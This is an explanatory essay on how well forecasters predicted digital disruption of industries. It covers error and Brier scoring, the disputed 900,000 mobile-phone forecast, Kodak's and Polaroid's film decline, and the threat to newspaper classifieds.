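# How accurately incumbents and analysts forecast the digital disruption of their industries

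## What a disruption forecast is and how to score one

Since the 1980s, executives, stock market analysts, consultants and engineers have tried to forecast how digital technology would affect established industries such as photography, newspapers, taxis, cable television and retail. Some came close. Others missed by a factor of ten or more, either by dismissing technologies that went on to take over an industry or by announcing the end of industries that are still in business. Forecasters now make similar claims about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. How much weight those claims deserve depends partly on how accurate the earlier forecasts were, and judging that requires first deciding what counts as a forecast and what counts as a miss.

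An incumbent is a firm already established in an industry when a new technology arrives. An analyst is someone paid to assess an industry from outside, such as a securities analyst at a bank, a market researcher or a consultant. Incumbents and analysts know different things and have different reasons to shade what they say. Disruption means that incumbents lose much of their revenue, or many of their customers, to a new technology or business model. A forecaster who wants a score has to replace "much" or "many" with a number. A disruption call is a dated statement, public or internal, that an industry will or will not be disrupted. A forecaster misses a disruption by wrongly saying that none is coming, or only a small or distant one, and raises a false alarm by forecasting one that doesn't arrive by the stated date or at the stated size.

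Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor who popularized the word "disruption" in the 1990s, used it more narrowly. In his sense, a disruptive product starts out worse by the standards of an incumbent's best customers, sells at the bottom of the market or to people who bought nothing before, and improves until it takes the main market as well. Christensen argued that incumbents lose because they sensibly listen to their best customers. Other scholars have since tested this theory against his own cases.

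### The four parts of a forecast

Most disruption forecasts combine claims about the direction of change, its timing, its size, and who gains or loses by it. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the rest.

In an invented example, a consultant tells printers of business forms in 2000 that electronic forms will take $4 billion of their $10 billion in yearly sales by 2005, and that the printers themselves will sell the electronic forms. Printed sales fall by only $1 billion by 2005. The loss reaches $4 billion in 2012, and software companies win nearly all of the new business. The consultant got the direction right but predicted four times the actual loss for 2005, was seven years early on the $4 billion, and named the wrong winners. In 2012 the consultant can still truthfully claim to have predicted a $4 billion loss, even if the advice ruined a printer who borrowed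 heavily in 2001 to open an electronic forms division.

The errors in size and timing here are the same miss measured in two ways. If you plot the printers' lost sales by year, the vertical gap between the forecast and the curve at 2005 is the error in size, and the horizontal gap at $4 billion is the error in timing. Which matters more depends on the decision. Someone valuing the printers in 2000 cares how much money is lost each year, while someone choosing a career in printing may only care that the losses eventually reach that level.

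Real cases come apart in the same way, and they did so long before computers. When Britain cut the price of a letter to one penny in 1840, the reform's keenest supporters predicted that use would rise faster than prices fell. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *False Hopes*, a magazine article of March 2003, gives the result: average rates fell by more than 80 percent, the number of letters rose by 122 percent within a year, and the Post Office's revenue dropped by 43 percent. The supporters had the direction of demand right and the direction of revenue wrong. (Revenue did pass its old level eventually, which makes this a miss on timing as well.)

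### Measuring the error

For a forecast with a number in it, the simplest score is the ratio error:

ratio error = forecast ÷ outcome

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast ten times too low scores 0.1, and one ten times too high scores 10. This score is better than the percentage error that journalists usually use, because a forecast of a positive quantity can never be more than 100 percent too low. A forecast ten times too low is 90 percent wrong and one a hundred times too low is 99 percent wrong, which makes the two look nearly the same. Forecasts that are too high by the same factors are 900 percent and 9,900 percent wrong.

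A plain average of these ratios gives overestimates more weight than underestimates. If one forecast is ten times too high and another is ten times too low, their ratios are 10 and 0.1, and the mean of 5.05 wrongly suggests a habit of overestimating. Taking the logarithm of each ratio first fixes this. In base 10, the two ratios become +1 and −1, which average to 0. The average of the logarithms shows whether a group of forecasters leans high or low. Averaging their absolute values instead shows how far off a typical forecast was, which can be a long way even when the group leans neither high nor low.

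Error in years is the forecast date minus the date when the world reached the level that the forecaster named. If someone forecasts a million users by 2000 and the millionth signs up in 1990, the forecast was ten years too slow. False alarms are hard to score this way because the level may never be reached. In that case, one can record only how many years overdue the forecast is so far.

Some forecasters give a probability instead, such as a 70 percent chance that an industry loses a quarter of its revenue within ten years. No single outcome can prove such a forecast right or wrong. What one can check, over many forecasts, is calibration: whether the events to which a forecaster gives 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The usual overall score comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form for yes-or-no events, it is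 the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten industries an 80 percent chance of disruption, and eight of them are disrupted. The forecasts for those eight score 0.04 each and the other two score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. If only four of the ten are disrupted, the average is 0.40, which is worse than saying 50 percent every time.

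A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which industries will be disrupted. An analyst who gave each of ten industries an 80 percent chance of disruption, and saw eight disrupted, would be perfectly calibrated but would have shown no ability to tell the eight from the other two. An analyst who said 100 percent for those eight and 0 percent for the other two would get a Brier score of zero, the best possible. The Brier score rewards this ability as well as calibration, which is the main reason to prefer it to a calibration check alone. Most disruption forecasts don't include a probability, so much of the historical record can be scored only by ratio error and error in years.

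### The mobile phone forecast

Probably the most famous bad forecast in this field is McKinsey & Company's 1980 forecast of mobile phone use. As the venture capitalist Bill Gurley retold it in 2014 on the blog Above the Crowd, AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, hired the consultants to forecast how many Americans would have mobile phones by 2000. McKinsey forecast 900,000, but the actual number was 109 million. AT&T believed the forecast and years later had to pay $12.6 billion to get back into the business.

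The outcome, at least, is well documented. In its yearly review of the industry, the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, counted 109.5 million subscribers in December 2000, roughly 39 percent of the population (FCC 2001). The ratio error is 0.9 ÷ 109.5, or 0.008, and its logarithm is about −2.1. Using the rounder figure of 109 million, the forecast was too low by a factor of 121.

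Measured in years, the forecast's error still looks large, but less extreme. Davis's chronology in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* puts the millionth American subscriber in 1987, so the country passed the level forecast for 2000 about thirteen years early. The factor of 121 works out at about 27 percent a year, compounded over the twenty years from 1980 to 2000. Underestimating a new product's growth by that much in any one year would be an ordinary mistake.

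It is much less clear who made the forecast. Gurley was quoting an unnamed article that had reached him through Twitter. A trade magazine piece, WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, tells the story in nearly the same words and adds that McKinsey thought the technology not worth pursuing. Odlyzko mentioned an "infamous McKinsey study" in 2003, again without a source. But the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia, writing in about 1994, when the United States had some 20 million subscribers, attributed the 900,000 to AT&T's own Bell Laboratories and did not mention McKinsey. *The Development of Cellular Phones*, an encyclopedia article, also attributes the forecast to AT&T and dates it to 1983. The number is consistent across accounts, but the forecaster and date vary, as they tend to in anecdotes.

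Other evidence about what AT&T believed is hard to square with the famous number. The company ran a trial in Chicago with 2,000 paying customers, partly to measure demand, and Davis reports that the results led to a conventional estimate of market potential of 2 percent of the population. In 1982 that would have been about 4.6 million people, which is five times the famous number but still far too low. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) recalls that many early estimates, based on 1 or 2 percent of the population, put subscribers below a million by 1990. Perhaps somebody later turned a forecast for 1990 into a forecast for 2000. That is only a guess, but it would shrink the error from a factor of 121 to a factor of about six.

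The second half of the anecdote, in which AT&T reads the forecast and gives up on mobile service, fits the record poorly. By Davis's account, AT&T spent years asking the regulator for radio frequencies, offered in 1979 to build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years, and set up a subsidiary to run mobile service nationwide. It lost that subsidiary when the settlement of a government antitrust case broke up the company and classed mobile service as local telephony, which went to the regional Bell companies. (People who had worked on AT&T's system helped Davis, so the account may favour the company, but the applications and licences were public.) Gregson (2001), in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the question of why AT&T let the licences go "urban legend" and lists three rival explanations: AT&T believed the gloomy forecasts, gave up mobile service to strengthen its position elsewhere, or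 wanted to keep the business but assumed that the government would refuse. A company as large as AT&T has no single belief to score, because people within it disagree. One of its lawyers told Gregson that "no one thought there was any future in this cellular stuff", while the marketing director of the mobile subsidiary thought it had enormous potential and was "just shocked" to lose it.

Better documented forecasts of the same market exist. In the early 1990s GTE, an incumbent telephone company, forecast 10 million American subscribers by the end of 1992 and about 40 million by 2000, according to Tech Monitor. RCR Wireless reports that analysts in 1993 thought the market could reach 25 million by 1997. For the outcomes, Odlyzko's *The many paradoxes of broadband* tabulates yearly counts for 1989 to 1994, and *Telecommunications* (1995), by the congressional auditors at GAO, gives a figure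 of more than 25 million by February 1995. In NBER's *New Products and Price Indices*, the economist Jerry Hausman estimates that there were about 55 million phones at the end of 1997.

| Forecast of US subscribers | Outcome | Ratio error | Logarithm | Years too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 by 2000 (author disputed, early 1980s) | 109.5 million | 0.008 | −2.09 | about 13 |
| Under 1 million by 1990 (many early estimates) | 5.3 million | under 0.19 | under −0.72 | about 3 |
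| 10 million by end of 1992 (GTE) | 11.0 million | 0.91 | −0.04 | under 1 |
| 25 million by 1997 (analysts, 1993) | about 55 million | 0.45 | −0.34 | 2 to 3 |
| 40 million by 2000 (GTE) | 109.5 million | 0.37 | −0.44 | 3 to 6 |

All of them are too low, but GTE was within a tenth of the truth a year or two ahead and off by a factor of nearly three for the end of the decade. Comparing forecasters without accounting for how far ahead they looked is therefore unfair to those who looked further. RCR Wireless thought the 1993 forecasts underestimated the market "just as severely" as the early ones, which were by then widely mocked. That is wrong by ratio error, since the 1993 forecasts' 0.45 is far better than the early ones' 0.19. It is roughly right if the error is spread over the years forecast, because the 1993 analysts fell short by about 22 percent a year over four years, and the early estimates,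 if they date from the launch of service in 1983, by at least 27 percent a year over seven.

The score also depends on which quantity is counted. GTE also expected the industry to be worth more than $25 billion by 2000, and the FCC put revenue that year at over $52.5 billion, a ratio error of about 0.48. GTE's revenue forecast was more accurate than its subscriber forecast because it had expected fewer customers with bigger bills.

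These numbers concern the size of a new market, so none of them is a forecast of disruption. A new market can grow enormous without hurting the incumbents if they own it. RCR Wireless noted that by 1999 companies from the old Bell system dominated the list of the largest American mobile operators. A forecaster in 1980 who got the 109 million exactly right would still have had to predict who would gain and who would lose.

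### Why lists of famous bad predictions give no base rate

The mobile phone story usually appears in lists of experts who now look foolish, which give readers the impression that experts are nearly always wrong about technology. The lists can't support that conclusion because they don't provide a base rate, which is how often something happened in a defined set of past cases. Calculating one requires counting both the failures and all the forecasts that could have failed. Twenty famous blunders might come from twenty-five forecasts or from twenty thousand. People who compile these lists choose forecasts that failed and leave out sensible ones from the same year because they aren't funny.

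People also repeat some failed forecasts to discredit the forecaster. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that by 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy was no greater than the fax machine's, and the fact-checking site Snopes describes the quotation as a meme that people use to discredit his other views. Critics seldom have a reason to repeat a successful forecast. Snopes' *Is This Cellphone Prediction from 1953 Real?* (2019) examines one that did resurface, in which an incumbent, the president of a Californian telephone company, told an audience that the telephone "in its final development" would be carried about.

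That prediction got the direction right, but it is nearly impossible to score further because "in its final development" gives no year. Many famous failed predictions have the same defect. A list in Scientific American includes Bill Gates's 1987 statement that OS/2 was "destined to be the most important operating system", which gives no date and no measure of importance. Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be "solved" in two years does have a deadline. The magazine counts it as a failure because spam had come to make up more than 90 percent of all email sent, though someone who counted only the spam that reaches an inbox might judge it less harshly. The most quoted line is that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, but there is no evidence that Gates said it, and he denies it.

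It is also unclear whether Gates believed his remark about OS/2. It comes from the foreword to a programmer's guide, and his company, Microsoft, was developing OS/2 with IBM and wanted programmers to write for it. Incumbents' public statements often raise the same doubt. A chief executive who tells shareholders that a new rival poses no threat may be forecasting, or may be trying to stop them from selling. Internal memos and budgets, when they survive, are better evidence of belief. Memories are worse, since a former employee asked twenty years later knows how things turned out.

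Someone who selects forecasts by their outcome can also reach whatever conclusion they like. Examples from the early history of mobile phones could make telecommunications forecasters look timid, while examples from the late 1990s would make them look credulous. Odlyzko found that investors and managers in the late 1990s believed in an "insatiable demand for bandwidth" and invested heavily in networks for traffic that was growing much more slowly than they assumed.

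To measure how often forecasts go wrong, a researcher has to choose a set in advance, such as every forecast a given magazine printed in a given decade, and then score all of them. This is laborious, but some researchers have done it with whole sets of predictions. Studying a single industry is not enough. Photography and newspapers attract so much study because their incumbents lost so much, so they are a poor guide to how often forecasts fail, though they are useful for seeing how a forecast goes wrong.

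## Photography: how fast digital cameras would replace film

Eastman Kodak's managers mostly knew that digital cameras would replace film, but they had much more trouble forecasting when, and they badly misjudged how much money would be left in photography afterward. Kodak is the usual example of an incumbent that failed to see a new technology coming, even though it built the first portable digital camera and spent heavily on the technology for decades. It had 90 percent of the film market in the 1970s. Its revenue peaked at nearly $16 billion in 1996, and by 2011 analysts expected only about $6.2 billion, according to an Economist article quoted in *Kodak on its deathbed* (Braverman, 2012). Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

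### The substitution curve

When a new technology replaces an old one, its share of sales usually follows an S-shaped path, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts switch. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, proposed a simple formula for this substitution curve:

f/(1 − f) = exp(b(t − t₀))

Here *f* is the new technology's share, *t* is the year, *t₀* is the year when the share reaches one half, and *b* sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new units sold to old ones. The formula assumes that this ratio grows by the same percentage every year, which is 35 percent if *b* is 0.3 and 65 percent if *b* is 0.5. Going from a 10 percent share to 90 percent raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so this takes 4.39/*b* years.

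| *b* | Growth of the ratio per year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 15.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.82 (cameras, estimated below) | 127% | 5.6 | 5.4 |

The formula is much easier to fit afterward than to use in advance. Two forecasters who both see a 1 percent share but guess 0.3 and 0.5 for *b* will disagree by six years about when the new technology reaches half the market. The formula also can't predict when the new technology will reach its first 1 percent, and it assumes the old technology eventually disappears.

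The most useful sales figures are in *Digital Photography and the Dynamics of Technology Innovation* (Zelten, 2002), an MIT thesis sponsored by Polaroid. In 2000, the world bought about 12 million digital cameras and 62 million film cameras, excluding disposables, so digital had 16 percent of sales. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of Kodak, reports that digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. If *t₀* is 2002, *b* is about 0.82, and digital's share takes a little over five years to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent.

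A curve can fit any two points, so a third is a useful check on the formula. Apple's QuickTake 100, which Kodak designed and manufactured, went on sale in 1994 and sold 80,000 in its first year, a little over 0.1 percent of the number of film cameras sold in a year. The formula gives 0.2 percent for the same period, which is close, considering that other companies were also selling a few digital cameras. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that worldwide digital camera sales first passed a million in 1999, while Zelten reports that sales in the United States alone passed a million in 1998. The formula gives a bit over two million worldwide in 1998. Since Americans bought about half of all digital cameras, Zelten's date looks more likely.

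Cameras changed over very fast once the change had begun. But Kodak made its money on film, and film sales depend on the cameras people own, which change much more slowly than the cameras they buy. Accurate statistics could therefore support the belief that film was safe. According to figures Zelten collected, Americans had about 200 million film cameras in use in 2000 and bought 17 million reloadable ones a year, so the stock equaled about twelve years of purchases. Amateurs worldwide took 72 billion pictures on film in 1999, and that number was still growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Americans also bought 250 million disposable cameras a year, all of which used film. Counting disposables cuts digital's worldwide share in 2000 from 16 percent to under 4 percent.

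### What Kodak expected

In 1975 Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, finished a working digital camera that recorded 10,000 pixels. His technical report the next year, which Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) quote in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, described a small colour camera with removable memory, whose pictures people could send over ordinary communication channels. He wrote that such a system might "substantially impact the way pictures will be taken in the future." Most of the details were right, but he gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored on timing. Kodak patented Sasson's camera but didn't sell it. Managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and they thought the pictures too poor and the cameras too expensive, all of which was true in the late 1970s.

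According to the same draft, Kodak predicted from 1978 onward that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s. If so, this is one of the best long-range forecasts of disruption on record, since digital cameras began outselling film cameras 24 years after 1978, within the predicted decade. But a ten-year window is generous, the draft doesn't give the share that counted as replacement, and the version of the history published in 2025 omits the claim.

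In August 1981 Sony showed reporters in Tokyo the Mavica, a filmless camera that stored up to 50 still video pictures on a small floppy disk. Observers took it as the start of a digital age in amateur photography. The camera had 279,300 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film has the equivalent of about 10 million. Sony expected to charge about $660, but the Mavica reached American shops in 1987 at $4,000. Sony's price forecast therefore has a ratio error of 0.17, which shows that companies attacking an industry can be as wrong about their own products as incumbents are.

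The best-known Kodak forecast dates from the same year. According to the story retold in *How Kodak Failed* (2018), one of Kodak's largest photofinishing customers asked Vince Barabba, its head of market intelligence, whether to worry about digital photography. With the chief executive's support, Barabba ran a large study of the technologies and how quickly customers might adopt them. He found that digital photography could replace film. Popular versions of the story add that Kodak had about ten years before it did.

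The study's forecast could mean ten years to prepare before digital cameras did any real damage, or ten years until they replaced film. The account is Barabba's own, told long afterward, and Vinokurova and Kapoor don't mention the study in their published history, so it seems fairest to score both readings. On the first reading, the damage should have begun around 1991. Kodak launched its first professional digital cameras that year, at $20,000 and up, and sold 974 of them by the end of 1994. Film sales began to fall in 2001, so the forecast was about ten years too early. On the second reading, it was eleven years too early about digital cameras replacing film cameras, and further off about the end of film itself.

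Kodak's warning was right that digital cameras would replace film, but its ten-year timeline was too short. People usually tell this story as if Kodak simply ignored an accurate warning. A manager who trusted the timeline would have built a large consumer digital business for the early 1990s and found almost no buyers.

### Twenty years of early calls

Kodak spent a lot of money on digital photography too soon. In July 1992 Ty Govatos, a securities analyst at Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, complained of Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he estimated was causing operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year. That would date its start to 1982, the year after the Mavica. The management scholar Mary Benner later found that this sort of scepticism was common among analysts who covered incumbents. Govatos was right that Kodak was losing money on digital photography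 and that there were no buyers yet, but digital cameras outsold film cameras ten years later.

Zelten writes that from the early 1990s, other forecasters predicted every year that the consumer market would take off within the next few years. They had some reason to think so. Around 1994, Korn and Owens reported in *Electronic Imaging at Kodak* that electronic systems had already changed almost all commercial and professional uses of photography, while amateurs had moved only their home movies, from film to video. Someone who watched newspapers and print shops would have concluded that film was finished, even though families were still taking their holiday photos on it.

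Differences in cost explain much of the gap. Estate agents, insurers and police forces used instant film. According to Zelten, a Polaroid camera cost $80 and each picture about a dollar. At those prices, a $1,000 digital camera would pay for itself after 920 pictures and a $500 one after 420, ignoring the cost of a computer. An insurance adjuster might take that many in a few months, and these customers switched quickly once prices neared $500. A family that shot a few rolls a year would have taken a decade to break even.

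Forecasters also had to decide how good a digital picture needed to be. In 1982 Kodak's chief executive, Walter Fallon, told a trade convention that an electronic camera would need about 18.5 million sensor elements to match a 35 mm frame of Kodak's new colour film. But a few months earlier another Kodak executive, Douglass Harvey, had pointed out that 80 percent of the film cameras in use cost less than $50, and that a digital camera could match their pictures with a little over 2 million pixels. Harvey's threshold proved far more useful. One-megapixel cameras fell below $1,000 in 1998, and worldwide sales reached 12 million two years later. Even in 2002, the year of the crossover, Kodak's best professional camera cost $4,995 and had 14 million pixels, still short of Fallon's standard.

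Kodak's products in between show that it took the higher standard of image quality seriously. Its Photo CD, on sale from 1992, stored about 100 film pictures on a disc at roughly 18 megapixels each. Kodak hoped that people who had seen these pictures would find those from rivals' digital cameras unacceptable, but customers accepted lower quality.

After so many false alarms, some well-informed people became too cautious just as the change arrived. Zelten, who worked on digital cameras at Polaroid, concluded in early 2002 that digital photography would not fully replace film. This is still literally true, because a few people still shoot film, but as an industry forecast it missed the disruption in the same year that digital cameras pulled ahead.

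### Forecasting the decline of film

Once film sales had started to fall, Kodak published forecasts of how fast they would decline, which are much easier to score than any forecast from 1981. In autumn 2004 the company expected the number of rolls sold by all manufacturers to fall by 10 to 12 percent worldwide that year, and by 18 to 20 percent in the United States. For 2005 it expected declines of up to 20 percent worldwide and up to 30 percent in the United States.

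The American forecasts were fairly accurate, although a forecast of "up to 30 percent" allows for any smaller decline. American consumers bought about 17 percent less film in the first nine months of 2004 than a year earlier, and about 22 percent less in the first half of 2005. The worldwide forecast was less accurate. By the middle of 2005, Kodak had raised its estimate of that year's decline from 20 percent to as much as 27 percent, which made the original estimate about three quarters of the new upper figure.

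Film use declined more slowly than film cameras' share of sales because people kept using the cameras they already had. On the substitution curve, that share would have dropped by nearly half between 2003 and 2004, while Kodak expected the world to use only about a tenth less film.

Those forecasts all concern industry-wide volume, but Kodak's shareholders cared about the company's revenue and profit, which moved differently. The dollar figures below are for the division that sold both film and consumer digital products, and all changes are year over year.

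| | First nine months of 2004 | First half of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Film bought by US consumers, all brands (volume) | −17% | −22% |
| Kodak's film shipments to US retailers (volume) | −19% | −35% |
| Kodak's worldwide revenue from film and related products | −14% | −30% |
| Division's revenue from traditional products | −$551 million | −$732 million |
| Division's revenue from digital products | +$577 million | +$272 million |
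| Division's gross profit | −$110 million | −$146 million |

In 2005 Kodak's shipments fell much faster than its customers' purchases, because shops were running down their stocks and Kodak was losing market share. Someone with a perfect forecast of American film use would still have overestimated Kodak's sales by a wide margin.

The lower half of the table shows a bigger problem, which is that gross profit fell in 2004 even though digital products replaced slightly more than all of the lost traditional revenue. The division's operating earnings rose, but only because Kodak cut advertising, jobs and research. In the first half of 2005, digital sales replaced only 37 cents of each dollar of traditional revenue lost. Kodak's *Form 10-Q* (2005) reported a net loss of $296 million for those six months, after a profit of $157 million a year earlier. Restructuring costs accounted for much of the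 difference.

Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, so it was easy to be too optimistic about the company at this point. *Kodak gets back in the picture*, a management briefing from about that time, said that reports of the company's death had been exaggerated and called it a winner in digital cameras, which was true by market share.

### Digital sales without film's profits

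Willy Shih joined Kodak in 1997 and ran its consumer digital division. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), he rejects the story that Kodak didn't see digital photography coming. He writes that senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film, but kept quiet in public because they were afraid of speeding it up. That makes Kodak's public statements from those years poor evidence of what its managers believed.

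His explanation for the failure begins with manufacturing. Colour film was so hard to make that only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. A factory had to lay as many as 24 chemical layers on a moving sheet of plastic, in the dark, at 300 feet a minute. Anyone can buy the parts for a digital camera, so a good engineer at a small company could put one together. Prices and margins fell, so Kodak could lead the market and still earn very little from it. Its digital photography business as a whole didn't break even until 2003.

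Securities analysts also had trouble with the timing. In September 2000, two Lehman Brothers analysts expected the digital business to break even in 2002. They were off by only one year, but Vinokurova and Kapoor note that forecasters had pushed the date back several times. Breaking even also would not have replaced the profits from film.

Shrinking the film business was expensive too. Kodak had built its coating machines for enormous runs, and film goes out of date, so it couldn't make ten years' supply and store it. Shih recalls a type of film whose yearly sales fell below a single production batch. For a while, prints for cinemas kept the factories busy enough to cover their fixed costs. The substitution curve for cinemas ran about ten years behind the one for cameras. Bordwell, in *Pandora's Digital Box*, counts 30 digital screens in the world at the end of 2000, 848 five years later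 and 36,103 at the end of 2010, which was about 30 percent of all screens. Between 2005 and 2010 *b* was about 0.8 or 0.9, much the same as for cameras. At that rate, half of all screens would have been digital by about the beginning of 2012, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy that January.

Kodak planned to replace its film profits with profits from printing. It had always sold cameras cheaply and made its money on film, and it thought ink could take film's place. The Lehman analysts agreed. They expected people to print a good part of their digital pictures at home and noted that ink cartridges were among the few products with margins that rivaled film's. Kodak hired Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, made him chief executive in 2005, and launched a line of consumer inkjet printers in 2007.

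Apple launched the iPhone the same year. As smartphone cameras and screens improved, most people stopped needing a separate camera and showed each other pictures on their phones instead of printing them. Shih admits that management didn't fully recognize what digital imaging would do to photo printing. Kodak's sales of inkjet photo paper were already falling in the first half of 2005, which was a hint, but the company blamed lower prices and competition from printing in shops. Few people would have concluded from one bad half-year that people's habits were changing.

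One of the better forecasts of this second disruption is in the same 2002 thesis in which Zelten underestimated the first. Zelten argued that CMOS, a cheaper kind of image sensor, was starting a new wave of products that might displace the leading digital camera makers. Phone makers later used CMOS sensors, though Zelten didn't predict the smartphone.

This defense of Kodak's managers rests partly on insiders' accounts. Shih ran one of the businesses in question, and Vinokurova and Kapoor relied partly on interviews with former Kodak employees, who have reputations to protect. Other witnesses remember more resistance to digital. A Techdirt writer who helped write a 1997 report urging Kodak to move to digital says in *Kodak Kills Off Kodachrome; Entertainment Industry Take Note* that the report met significant pushback. Stephen Waybright, a former Kodak engineer, commented under Shih's article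 that by 1993 it was fairly easy to project when online photo services would become practical, and that Kodak wanted digital growth only where it wouldn't reduce film sales. *Festschrift*, an essay on Kodak's research laboratories, likewise describes a conservative management that was slow to adapt.

These accounts can be reconciled. Vinokurova and Kapoor concede that fear of hurting film probably influenced some decisions, but they show convincingly, from budgets and products as well as memories, that ignorance can't be the main explanation. Kodak spent more than 5 percent of its revenue on research for forty years, built the first megapixel sensor in 1986 and sold dozens of digital products. A bolder Kodak could perhaps have dominated online photo sharing, but it would still have needed a business as profitable as film, and no company selling digital cameras had one for long.

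### Polaroid and Fujifilm

Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film, was the first to go bankrupt. It filed in October 2001, before digital cameras had outsold film cameras. Its customers in insurance, property and police work were among the first to have a good reason to switch, so a forecast for the whole camera market would have greatly overestimated how long Polaroid had. In a 2000 study, Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti found that Polaroid had developed good digital technology early. They put much of the blame on senior managers who could not give up the belief that profits come from film and other supplies. Zelten, who worked at Polaroid, similarly recalls that film paid for the digital projects and that colleagues often saw the people working on them as an unwelcome sign of what was coming.

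Fujifilm faced the same collapse in film sales as Kodak and survived it. An earlier draft of *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) found that the two companies spent similar shares of their sales on research, so higher research spending doesn't explain Fujifilm's survival. Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals and coatings to enter other industries, including drugs and cosmetics. Shih thinks Kodak might have done the same, but only by leaving a great consumer business while it was still making billions.

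Kodak had tried something similar earlier. It bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988, and by 1991 drugs and copiers brought in more than two fifths of its sales. But the purchase left it with heavy debts, and film was the only business producing enough cash to support the others. In 1994 Kodak sold Sterling's businesses for a total of about $6.2 billion, and around the same time it spun off Eastman Chemical, now a major manufacturer of chemicals and plastics. Its managers had decided to concentrate on photography, where they expected digital technology to bring growth. Digital photography did grow, but most of the profit went to other companies.

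## Newspapers: which revenue the internet would take

Newspaper executives foresaw much of what computers would do to their product, and some of them correctly named the revenue most at risk. They were much worse at predicting who would take it, when, and what the new rivals would charge. Outside forecasters who made numerical predictions for the industry mostly expected slow growth until shortly before the collapse. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010, according to industry figures cited in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021).

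### How classifieds paid for the news

Around 1990, American newspapers sold a single bundle to readers and advertisers. Readers paid a low price for news, sport, comics and listings. Shops and national brands bought display advertisements, the large ones that ran beside the articles. Employers, landlords, car dealers and people selling household goods bought classified advertisements, the small ones sorted by category in their own section. In 2000, readers paid newspapers $11 billion, less than a quarter of what advertisers paid, and classifieds brought in 40 percent of advertising revenue.

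Classifieds were also unusually profitable. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Newspaper That Almost Seized the Future* (2011), a history of the San Jose Mercury News, explains that classifieds took fewer people to produce than other advertising. Most cities had only one big paper, so anyone with a job or a house to advertise had to pay its price. Sales staff sat by the phone and said they "took" classifieds rather than sold them.

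A rough example shows why losing classified revenue hurts a paper so much. Suppose a paper has yearly revenue of $100 million, split in the same proportions as the whole industry's in 2000, and a profit margin of 20 percent. For every dollar of classifieds it loses, it saves 20 cents in paper, ink and clerks. Its other costs stay the same because it still needs reporters, presses and trucks.

| $ million a year | At the start | Half of classifieds gone | 71% of classifieds gone |
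|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Display advertising | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Classified advertising | 32.7 | 16.3 | 9.5 |
| Costs | 80.0 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Profit | 20.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

In the last column, the paper keeps all its readers and display advertising but makes almost no profit. To recover the money, the publisher would have to double the paper's price without any reader cancelling. Losing a tenth of the readers would at first cost less than $2 million. The 71 percent is how much the industry's classified revenue actually fell between 2000 and 2010.

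In 1991 a recession cut the Mercury News's job advertisements by 10 percent, and its general manager, Kathy Yates, wondered what would happen if the paper lost 25 percent. "It's a totally different business," she concluded. But classified revenue soon recovered, and the question came to seem hypothetical.

### The warning at Knight Ridder

The Mercury News belonged to Knight Ridder, a chain of about thirty papers that had already lost money by starting an electronic service too early. In the 1980s it spent $50 million on Viewtron, which sent news, messages and shopping to television sets in Florida over telephone lines. When Knight Ridder closed Viewtron in 1986, its chairman, James Batten, said that the technology was "not likely to be a threat" to newspapers' advertising or readership any time soon. Batten was talking about videotex, the system behind Viewtron, and videotex never did threaten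 newspapers, but people now quote his remark as a blunder.

Robert Ingle, the Mercury News's executive editor, thought Viewtron had simply come too soon. In a January 1990 report to his superiors, he forecast that home computers and modems would be common, along with flat screens, portable devices and software that managed information for its owner. People would gather electronically in "communities of interest" instead of by neighborhood. Ingle proposed a cheap experimental online service, Mercury Center. *A Cautionary Tale for Old Media* (2007) quotes its aim as "extending the life and preserving the franchise of the newspaper." He warned that papers would lose their hold on listings for jobs, homes and cars. He expected competitors but didn't say what kind.

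At the time, only 13 percent of homes in the paper's county, the heart of Silicon Valley, had a computer and modem. Ingle described the technology very well, nearly four years before the web browsers that made the internet popular.

By 1997 Ingle was correctly warning other publishers that they would lose their classified monopoly and, with it, the money for journalism. But he wrongly expected Microsoft to end the monopoly through Sidewalk, a network of online city guides that it sold two years later. When Ingle gave his warning, Craig Newmark, a programmer, had already been running free listings from his San Francisco apartment for two years, and two Stanford students were developing the search engine that became Google.

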